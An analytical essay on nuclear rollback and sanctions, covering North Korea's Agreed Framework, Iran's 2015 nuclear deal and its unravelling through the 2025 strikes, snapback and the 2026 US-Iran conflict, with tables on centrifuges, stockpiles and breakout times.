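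Much of the uncertainty concerns uranium. NTI puts the stock of weapons-grade plutonium at 66 to 81 kilograms, enough for 13 to 16 bombs at roughly 5 kilograms each. Most of an arsenal of 60 would therefore depend on highly enriched uranium, which comes from centrifuge halls that are much easier to hide than a reactor. A deal covering only the known plants would be worth less now than in 1994, when the known program was a few large buildings at a single site.

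### Were the earlier deals thrown away?

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea seven times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the United States wasted several chances to contain the program. He thinks American officials repeatedly abandoned agreements over violations without considering what North Korea would do without limits. His strongest example is 2002. The evidence of enrichment was troubling, but North Korea was years from making bomb fuel that way, and the American response left it free to use the plutonium in the 8,000 rods. Hecker also regrets the failure at Hanoi, because Yongbyon was North Korea's only source of plutonium and tritium, a gas used in more advanced bombs.

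The Agreed Framework also prevented more than it usually gets credit for. North Korea's two larger reactors decayed during the freeze and never ran. American intelligence estimated in 2002 that together they could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some fifty bombs at 5 kilograms each.

Bolton and other critics reply that North Korea would have cheated on any deal. It bought centrifuges while taking the oil, and it helped Syria build a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007, during the six-party talks. It refused sampling in 2008, and in 2012 it broke a promise within weeks of making it. Hecker accepts much of this record. He describes North Korea as pursuing diplomacy and weapons at the same time, so that it could fall back on one if the other failed.

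The critics are persuasive about full disarmament, but their case against a freeze is weaker. Inspectors could monitor the plutonium plants, which stayed shut for eight years. The enrichment purchases show that North Korea wanted to keep a way to build a bomb, which is a reason to doubt that it would ever have accepted thorough inspections, but they are not evidence that the United States gained anything by ending the freeze. It is harder to judge whether a fully honored Agreed Framework would have led to rollback, because the United States was late in meeting most of its commitments and North Korea was already hedging by the late 1990s.

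After its 2006 nuclear test, North Korea closed plants, blew up a cooling tower and accepted pauses, but it never handed over or dismantled a bomb under any agreement. In June 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, suggested to Trump that denuclearization proceed in phases. Lee's plan starts with a halt, as the 1994 deal did, and would leave the existing warheads for later.

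## Iran accepts limits on enrichment, 2006–2016

Iran never built a bomb, but by 2013 it could have made the material for one within months. In July 2015 it agreed with six powers to give up much of that ability under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, disposed of nearly all its enriched uranium and disabled the core of an unfinished reactor. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear program. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of nuclear sanctions helping to shrink a nuclear program. But most of the limits were temporary, and Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in storage.

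### More sanctions and more centrifuges

In August 2002 satellite images exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a suspected heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran suspended enrichment the next year while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The United States stayed out of those talks and opposed any enrichment in Iran, so, as Pauly points out, Iran had no reason to think that a deal with the Europeans would restrain Washington. The talks failed in 2005 and Iran resumed enrichment. In February 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

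The UN Security Council told Iran in July 2006 to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed its first sanctions, which covered only trade and finance connected with the nuclear program. The United States also shut Iranian banks out of its financial system. Hassan Rouhani, later Iran's president, estimated that the banking restrictions raised the cost of imports by 10 to 30 percent, which Iran could afford. The measures imposed from 2010 onward did far more damage.

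| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | UN Resolution 1929 adds financial restrictions and a ban on major arms sales |
| July 2010 | US law threatens foreign banks that deal with Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other sanctioned bodies |
| January 2012 | EU freezes the Iranian central bank's assets |
| March 2012 | SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, cuts off sanctioned Iranian banks |
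| 2012 | EU embargo on Iranian oil |
| August 2012 | US law locks Iran's oil earnings in accounts abroad |

Resolution 1929 mentioned a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work. It did not ban Iranian oil, but the EU used that wording to justify its own embargo. American banking laws made foreign banks choose between Iranian business and access to the American financial system, which was worth far more to most of them. Iran often could not bring the payments into the country even when it found a buyer for its oil.

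The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* gives these estimates of the effects:

| | 2011 | Under the heaviest sanctions | 2016, after relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | 2.5 million | About 1 million | 2.35 million |
| Oil revenue | $120 billion | $35 billion (2013) | About $50 billion |
| Inflation | Accelerating | 50 to 70 percent | Below 10 percent by June |

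Iran's currency, the rial, lost about 56 percent of its value on unofficial markets between January 2012 and January 2014. The economy shrank by 9 percent in the two years to March 2014. Mismanagement made both declines worse. The official inflation rate was lower than the estimate in the table. Sanctions relief later restored the volume of oil exports but not the revenue, because oil prices had collapsed.

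Sanctions may have slowed Iran's nuclear program, but they did not stop it from growing. In November 2012 the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* reported that Iran had added 644 centrifuges since August at Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain, and nearly 1,000 at Natanz. Iran's total output of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride rose by 735 kilograms to 7,611 over the same three months, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program*.

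### Why Iran agreed

Economic pain is the most obvious explanation. Rouhani won the presidential election of June 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions, and he told voters that running centrifuges was good only if people's lives were running too. But on May 31, before the vote, Katzman (2013) judged in *Iran Sanctions* that sanctions had not hurt enough to force Iran's key leaders to compromise. The Congressional Research Service revised that judgment after the election, saying in an update excerpted by The Iran Primer that the public and some leaders now seemed willing to accept limits.

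The talks began before Rouhani was elected. American officials secretly met an Iranian delegation in Oman in the summer of 2012, when his hard-line predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was still president. The supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had the final say under both men. But the talks moved much faster after Rouhani took office, and produced a draft agreement within months.

The American position on enrichment had also changed. The Bush administration had opposed any enrichment in Iran, but in 2006 it joined an offer to allow some under a final agreement if Iran first suspended its program. In August 2013 the Obama administration said it would consider very limited enrichment under close monitoring. The interim deal that November let Iran keep enriching to 5 percent during the negotiations, and its text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, described a future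 "mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent, dilute its 20 percent uranium and install no more centrifuges in exchange for access to $7 billion of its frozen money.

Pauly thinks the enrichment offer mattered less than it seems, because Iran had known since 2006 that any deal would leave it with some centrifuges. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, told him much the same. But the earlier offer required Iran to stop enriching first and trust that it could resume later, while the interim deal let it continue. In the compliance rule, this concession lowered V, the value of what Iran had to give up.

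Obama first tried diplomacy in 2009, when he offered talks without preconditions and wrote twice to Khamenei, but Iran made no concessions. Pauly takes this as evidence that a softer approach was not enough while sanctions were still bearable. But Obama was still demanding that Iran end enrichment, so nobody had yet tested what Iran would do if allowed to continue. By the time the United States offered to allow enrichment, the heavy sanctions were in place. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects, though it is hard to see Iran accepting the deal without both.

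### Reassuring Iran

The third change, according to Pauly, was that the United States worked to convince Iran that a nuclear deal would bring sanctions relief. Since 1979, the United States had imposed sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear program. Iranian negotiators feared that it would lift a nuclear sanction and then reimpose the same penalty on other grounds.

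The Americans therefore limited the talks to the nuclear issue and went through the sanctions one by one. Some were hard to classify. The central bank, for example, was under sanctions partly for money laundering, but Iran was very unlikely to sign a deal that left the bank cut off from the global financial system. The negotiators kept the money-laundering label but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT. They also wrote a new Security Council resolution to replace the old ones, which had mixed nuclear and missile restrictions. According to Pauly, the wording of the new resolution was the last thing they settled before Iran agreed to the deal.

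In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel an executive agreement with "the stroke of a pen". The Obama administration did not have the votes to ratify a treaty, so it negotiated a law that gave Congress until September 17 to reject the deal. Obama could veto a rejection, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The law passed in May with huge majorities. It showed Iran that Obama could suspend the sanctions, but it did not bind the next president.

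Israel might also have spoiled a deal by bombing Iran's nuclear plants. The Obama administration refused to give Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed, while showing Israeli officials that the United States could destroy the plants itself. It also sent senior officials to Israel so often that an attack would probably have come during a visit. Israel's debate over a strike had died down by mid-2012, and Pauly considers it significant that Iran entered negotiations only afterward. If military threats had driven Iran's decisions, it should have conceded when the danger was greatest. But the oil embargo and the SWIFT cut-off also came in 2012, so the timing fits economic pressure just as well.

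The last difficulty was Iran's past weapons work, of which the IAEA had published detailed evidence in 2011. The powers did not insist on a confession. "We knew, and they knew that we knew," the American negotiator Jake Sullivan told Pauly. Iran admitted little beyond its well-known dealings with the Khan network, but it let the agency take samples at Parchin, a military site. In its final report, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and continued some of the work later.

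In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's archive on its nuclear weapons work. Pauly compares the documents with what the IAEA had already reported and finds a lot of new detail but few surprises. One surprise was an unfinished tunnel complex under Parchin, meant for making uranium bomb cores. Israeli officials say they and the Americans knew about the tunnels but not their purpose.

Pauly rates the assurances of 2012–15 as highly credible, which seems generous. Most of the evidence on what Iran believed comes from American officials, and in April 2015 Khamenei was still warning his officials not to trust the other side's promises. A simpler possibility is that Iran did not need to trust the United States very much, because it could reverse many of its own steps far more easily than South Africa could have rebuilt its bombs. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat any return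 of sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

### What Iran gave up

The interim deal stopped Iran from installing more centrifuges, so counts from just before it are a good guide to what Iran had in 2015. The Iran Primer's *UN Report* gives the number installed at Natanz in November 2013, and the Bipartisan Policy Center gives the number running. The stockpile figure below comes from the IAEA (2014), and the stockpile kept growing under the interim deal. The breakout estimates come from Senator Manchin's office's overview of the deal. The table's January 2016 entries are what inspectors confirmed in the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

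| | Before the deal | January 16, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, installed | 15,420 basic IR-1 centrifuges and 1,008 newer IR-2m machines | 5,060 IR-1s |
| Natanz, running | 8,840 | None enriching that day, 5,060 allowed |
| Fordow | 2,784 centrifuges, 696 of them enriching to 20 percent | 1,044 centrifuges, no enrichment and no nuclear material |
| Low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | 8,290 kg in November 2014, about 10,000 kg by the time of the deal | No more than 300 kg |
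| Highest enrichment level | 20 percent until the interim deal | 3.67 percent |
| Arak reactor | Under construction | Core vessel removed and filled with concrete |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year |

Iran turned its remaining uranium enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel, diluted it or sent it abroad. It also agreed to rebuild the Arak reactor to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to ship the reactor's spent fuel out of the country for as long as it ran.

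Iran stored its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under constant IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them. It could also continue limited research on more advanced models, including the IR-6 and IR-8.

### Why the stockpile mattered

Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is a concern, even though a weapon normally needs about 90 percent, because most of the effort goes into the early part of enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. Removing 800 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 200, or 3.5 percent. Removing 165 more gives 20 percent, and removing only another 27 gives about 90 percent.

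In practice some U-235 ends up in the waste, and the work also depends on how thoroughly the plant strips it out. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For uranium in which a fraction x is U-235, they use the function

φ(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln[(1 − x) / x]

If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with U-235 fractions f, p and w, the work in SWU is

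P × φ(p) + W × φ(w) − F × φ(f)

The next table applies this formula to making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent U-235, roughly enough for one bomb of a more efficient design than South Africa's. It assumes the waste contains 0.3 percent U-235.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7 percent | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 0 |
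| 3.67 percent | 665 kg | 1,730 SWU | 64 percent |
| 20 percent | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 38 kg | 110 SWU | 98 percent |

Enriching uranium to the deal's limit takes nearly two-thirds of the work of reaching weapon grade. Hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the 8,290 kilograms of it Iran had in late 2014 would have been enough for about eight bombs after further enrichment. The 300 kilograms Iran could keep under the deal were less than a third of what it needed for one bomb.

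The 20 percent uranium was even closer to weapon grade. In November 2013 Iran had about 133 kilograms of it in a form ready for further enrichment, and the Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that a weapon would require at least 155 kilograms. The table gives a lower figure, 114 kilograms, because estimates differ on the size of a bomb and the amount lost in processing.

A rough calculation shows how the cuts to the stockpile and to the centrifuges worked together. Suppose each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year. The time needed to make one bomb's worth of material would then be:

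| | Plenty of low-enriched uranium | Only 300 kg of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,536 IR-1s, as running in 2013 | 2.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s, as allowed by the deal | 4.5 months | 10.2 months |

Cutting Iran's uranium stockpile alone would have added slightly more time than cutting its centrifuges alone. If Iran had removed the centrifuges but kept its uranium, it would still have been less than five months from having enough material for a bomb. These figures fit the published estimates reasonably well, but they leave out the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges and the chance that it would bring others out of storage. Iran would then need more time to turn the material into a weapon.

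### Iran goes first

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) promised sanctions relief once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed its main nuclear steps. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 on July 20, 2015. The IAEA gave its confirmation on January 16, 2016, and most nuclear sanctions ended or were suspended the same day.

This protected the other side from giving relief in return for promises that Iran did not keep. But Iran had to ship out its uranium and fill the Arak vessel with concrete before it got the main benefits. The interim relief may have made that risk easier for Iran to accept.

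The EU ended its main economic sanctions, but the United States mostly waived its own and left the laws in place. The administration had promised to ask Congress to change some of those laws after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2016) notes that most restrictions on American companies stayed in force. Foreign firms also still faced penalties for dealing with Iranians under sanctions for terrorism, missiles or human rights abuses. Many banks avoided business with Iran because they feared breaking the remaining rules. Iran's economy still grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, mostly because of oil and gas, but Khamenei complained that the United States was keeping Iran from benefiting from the deal.

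The limits on Iran had different lifetimes.

| Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|
| 10 years | No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching, all of them IR-1s |
| 15 years | Enrichment capped at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kg, no enrichment at Fordow, no reprocessing |
| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | Promise never to seek or acquire nuclear weapons |

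### Snapback

The negotiators also had to decide how sanctions could return if Iran cheated. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary Security Council resolution to reimpose them. Under the negotiators' solution, known as snapback, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted.

1. A party to the deal complains to a joint commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle the dispute.
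2. If that fails, foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board get another 15 days.
3. The commission has up to 5 more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining party still sees a serious violation, it can notify the Security Council.
5. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. Otherwise the old UN sanctions return, unless the Council decides differently.

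The process takes about 65 days if nobody extends a deadline. The vote is on continuing the relief, so any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto it.

Snapback made the threat of punishment for cheating more credible, but it also allowed a single permanent member to bring back the UN sanctions even if Iran was complying. Iran had no comparable way to force the others to deliver sanctions relief. It could complain to the same commission, but if that failed, its only remedy was to stop complying itself. The procedure also did not prevent the United States from restoring its own sanctions, as it did in 2018. Snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

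### A reversal or a pause?

The deal can be called a reversal because inspectors could measure what Iran gave up. Iran got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, emptied Fordow of nuclear material and gave up the core of a reactor. Its estimated breakout time grew at least fourfold. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the American official in charge of implementation, Stephen Mull, testified in May 2016 that Iran had taken dozens of steps to "limit, freeze, or roll back" its program. Iran did this without a war and under a government that stayed in power, while the United States still had sanctions on it for other reasons.

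Those who see the deal as only a pause in Iran's program can point to the hall full of centrifuges that Iran kept at Natanz. Iran could make limited numbers of advanced machines after eight years, at first without rotors, and the main limits on its stockpile and enrichment level would expire after fifteen. Its engineers kept their knowledge and continued some of their research. The Security Council had told Iran in 2006 to stop enriching. Judged against that demand, Iran won the dispute over whether it could enrich at all, because the deal the Council endorsed in 2015 let it run 5,060 centrifuges.

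*Understanding Nuclear Restraint* (Jacob, 2023) distinguishes between slowing, stopping and rolling back a nuclear program. The Iran deal did some of each: it rolled back the stockpile, stopped enrichment at Fordow and slowed it at Natanz. Iran would need a long time to replace the uranium that had left the country, but it only had to reinstall the centrifuges it had put in storage, so the deal merely suspended much of its ability to produce more enriched uranium.

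## Iran exceeds the limits after the US withdrawal, 2018–2026

For more than three years after January 2016, IAEA inspectors found Iran within the limits of the nuclear deal, except that it slightly exceeded its heavy-water allowance twice in 2016. President Trump took the United States out of the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions it had lifted. Over the next eight years the United States put more pressure, first economic and then military, on Iran than it had before the deal, but the two governments reached no lasting settlement. By June 2025 Iran had almost fifty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. American and Israeli bombing then wrecked its main enrichment plants, but the IAEA does not know how much of the uranium is left or where it is.

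### Sanctions on a state that was complying

The administration's main complaint was that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026), Trump wanted a broader agreement that would cover both. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, leave Syria and stop backing groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. His list brought back disputes that the Obama administration had worked hard to keep out of the nuclear talks.

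The sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's oil exports fell by more than half and the country entered its worst economic crisis in forty years. European companies left Iran even though their governments still supported the deal, because they could not risk losing access to the American financial system. Britain, France and Germany set up a trading company to get around the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods.

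Iran kept to the limits for another year while it waited for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. Then it began to exceed the limits.

| Date | What the United States did | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Left the deal | Stayed within the limits |
| November 2018 | Restored oil and banking sanctions, with exemptions for eight buyers | Stayed within the limits |
| May 2019 | Ended the exemptions | Announced that it would drop its commitments in stages |
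| July 2019 | Kept the sanctions in place | Passed the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit |
| September 2019 | Put Iran's central bank under terrorism sanctions | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Added more sanctions | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Killed General Qasem Soleimani | Dropped the cap on the number of centrifuges |
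| January 2021 | Changed presidents | Began enriching to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Offered talks | Ended the wider inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Began indirect talks on restoring the deal | Began enriching to 60 percent |

The steps of 2019 were small, and Iran said it would reverse them if relief returned. It was trying to use its nuclear program to compel the Europeans to deliver the trade they had promised. The steps of 2021 were more serious. In November 2020 assassins, very probably working for Israel, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and cut back inspections unless sanctions ended. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz.

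The compliance rule helps explain why sanctions could not hold Iran to the old limits. The United States was punishing Iran whether or not it kept to the limits, so q, the chance of punishment after compliance, was as high as p, the chance of punishment after refusal. The administration wanted Iran to meet the new demands instead, but these required Iran to give up more than it had in 2015, in return for a promise from the government that had just abandoned the previous one. The terrorism sanctions on the central bank were also the kind of relabeling that Iranian negotiators had feared before 2015.

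President Biden tried to restore the deal. Iran asked him to guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it, which he could not do. Iran also asked him to remove its Revolutionary Guard from the American list of terrorist organizations, where Trump had placed it in 2019. The talks stalled in 2022. By 2024 Iran was again exporting roughly 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to China, while it continued to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

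### The bombing of June 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025, restored his policy of "maximum pressure" and opened direct talks with Iran. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on June 13. That morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

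The IAEA estimates that on June 13 Iran had this much enriched uranium:

| Form and enrichment level | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Hexafluoride, up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 20 percent | 184.1 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 60 percent | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Before the deal, Iran had held only about two-thirds as much enriched uranium as it did in June 2025, and none of it was enriched above 20 percent. ThePrint reports that, by an IAEA measure, the uranium enriched to 60 percent would alone be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Other estimates put the number at eleven, depending on how much uranium each bomb needs.

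Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Trump administration said the strikes had greatly set back Iran's ability to make weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA thought the delay was a matter of months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

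### Snapback is used

The United States had already tried in August 2020 to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions without a vote in favor. It argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members replied that it had lost the right to use snapback by leaving the deal, and the Council took no action on the request.

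Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so they had a much better claim than the United States to use the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. They began it on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On September 9 Iran signed an agreement in Cairo with the IAEA on how inspections would resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. Ten days later only four members of the Security Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old UN measures returned on September 28.

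Snapback worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but the two countries refused to recognize their return. The restored resolutions also required Iran to suspend all enrichment, a demand it had rejected from 2006 until the powers dropped it. The threat of snapback had led Iran to sign a plan for inspections, the Cairo agreement. In November, after the sanctions had returned, the IAEA's board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

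The economic effect of the UN sanctions is hard to separate from that of the American ones, which were already in force. Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026) cites a World Bank forecast, made before the war, that Iran's economy would shrink by 2.3 percent in 2026, partly because of the reimposed UN sanctions. In late December 2025 the collapse of the rial set off mass protests. The government cut off the internet and, by some estimates, killed more than six thousand people. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) notes that the security forces stayed loyal. In 2013 economic hardship had helped elect a president who wanted a deal, but this time it led to a revolt that the government put down without changing its nuclear policy.

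### War, an interim agreement and two blockades

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with IAEA chief Rafael Grossi advising on inspections. Iran would not agree to end all enrichment. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Trump said one aim was to keep Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon, but he also urged Iranians to seize control of their government. If the aim was to overthrow Iran's leaders, they had little reason to think that surrendering the uranium would save them.

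Iran responded with missile and drone attacks across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Almost 21 million barrels of oil and oil products had passed through the strait each day in the first half of 2025 (Ferragamo 2026, *The Strait of Hormuz*). The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in early April, but talks in Islamabad failed, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. Each side was now using economic pressure to try to make the other concede.

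On June 14 Pakistan announced an interim agreement, which the two presidents signed three days later. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out its main terms:

- Both sides would stop fighting and refrain from threatening or using force.
- Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and the strait would reopen at once.
- At a minimum, Iran's highly enriched uranium would be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision.
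- The United States would end all its sanctions on Iran and support an end to the UN ones.
- The two sides would negotiate a final nuclear deal, including the future of enrichment, within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the talks.

Washington gave some relief immediately by licensing Iranian oil sales until August 21. Under the 2015 deal, Iran completed its main nuclear steps before most of the relief arrived. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying that it expected the Security Council to endorse a final deal and that Tehran "will learn from past experience". The Council had unanimously endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States still withdrew in 2018.

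The agreement was weak in other ways. It mentioned the two countries' allies, but Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel was not bound by it, and he kept troops in southern Lebanon. Trump threatened to resume attacks if the talks failed. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan to let inspectors into the bombed sites before a final agreement.

The deal broke down over shipping before the two sides settled any nuclear details. In late June the United States accused Iran of sending drones against two ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and retaliated. In July Iran targeted three tankers. Trump declared the deal "over" and American forces hit about 90 targets in one night, according to Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government*. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) dates the renewed blockade to July 13. There is no sign that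 Iran had diluted any uranium by then.

In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the US Navy could keep up the blockade indefinitely (The Straits Times, *US eyes indefinite Iran naval blockade as oil supply shortfall deepens*, 2026). Washington also began what it called an "economic asphyxiation" campaign against Iran's trade and finances. The pressure also hurt the United States. Oil rose above $100 a barrel again in September, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war's unpopularity for the Republicans' loss of Congress in November.

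Qatar gave Iran a draft peace plan in late October. A senior Iranian official called it unacceptable and said Tehran would maintain its nuclear position, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026). The mediators' basic idea was for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that Washington had put off the nuclear details in June but now wanted concessions on them at the start. Iranian officials were reportedly reviewing nuclear proposals in early November.

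The United States and Iran had still not reached an agreement by early December. On December 1, a Qatari official said that contacts were continuing, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026), which described an impasse of several months. Five days later, Iran's state-run Press TV set out Tehran's view in *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026). It said Washington had to choose between a costly military campaign and accepting seven Iranian conditions, and questioned whether the United States would honor another agreement.

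### What the inspectors know

Since June 2025 Iran has kept the IAEA out of every nuclear site that Israel and the United States bombed. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the agency inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power station.

| | Last firm information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 440.9 kg on June 13, 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
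| Natanz and Fordow | Enriching uranium in June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged, condition not inspected |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it on June 12, 2025 | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
| Centrifuge production | Access to workshops until February 2021 | Number of machines unknown |

Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance in satellite images but could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the uninspected plant is in the same tunnels. If they are right, Iran may have both the uranium and a place to enrich it further. The agency cannot tell whether the plant was still empty when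 the bombing began, and it may be of little use if it was.

Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and its European allies replied in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason prevents inspectors from returning. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded that the attacks had caused any non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

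The attacks help explain why Iran now keeps the inspectors out, since an accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also give Israel and the United States a list of targets. But Iran had stopped giving the IAEA access to its centrifuge workshops more than four years before the bombing, and the agency was already investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites.

### What force destroyed

The bombing damaged Iran's ability to make a weapon. It hit the enrichment plants and the conversion facilities at Isfahan, which Iran would need to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal for a bomb, and it killed scientists. But Iran had already done most of the work of enriching its 60 percent uranium to weapon grade, and it keeps the benefit of that work as long as it keeps the uranium.

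A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Iran has a hidden plant with 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, less than a third of the number the 2015 deal allowed it to run. The IR-1 is Iran's oldest type, and each one does 0.9 separative work units a year.

| Starting material | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 3.5 years |
| 3.67 percent | About 15 months |
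| 20 percent | About 4 months |
| 60 percent | About 1 month |

Iran would still have to build the bomb itself, and nobody has shown that such a plant exists. But the calculation helps explain why destroying the known plants would have set Iran back further if the uranium had also been gone. In 2016 Iran had removed most of its uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors had measured what was left.

Iran's knowledge of centrifuges is hard to destroy. Iranian engineers had been running them for almost two decades, and an unknown number of people can design and build them. Attacks can kill some of these people, but outside governments still wouldn't know how many are left.

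The damage will also make any future accounting harder. South African staff helped the IAEA reconstruct the history of an enrichment plant that was still standing. In Iran, bombs may have burst containers, buried material and destroyed records. If a tenth of the uranium enriched to 60 percent were missing, Iran could be unable to prove that it had not hidden enough for a nuclear weapon, even if the bombing had caused the loss.

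### Did the withdrawal waste a working deal?

Critics of the withdrawal argue that it ended a reversal that was working. The order of events supports them, because Iran stayed within the main limits for a year after Trump left the deal and exceeded them only when no sanctions relief came. The deal's caps on Iran's enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031. Iran might have cheated, but under those limits it could not have openly accumulated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 2025.

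The critics also say that targets learned from the withdrawal not to trust promises of relief. Iran's requests for guarantees in 2021 and 2022 fit this claim, as does its success in getting relief at the start of the 2026 agreement. After the April ceasefire, Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) asked whether the United States could give Iran credible assurances against new strikes. But Khamenei had warned against trusting Washington before the 2015 deal, and complaining of broken promises is also a useful bargaining tactic. Iran did sign another agreement in 2026, so the withdrawal seems to have led Iran to demand more for a deal without making one impossible. There is less evidence that the withdrawal affected other countries. North Korea, for example, had refused to give up its bombs long before 2018.

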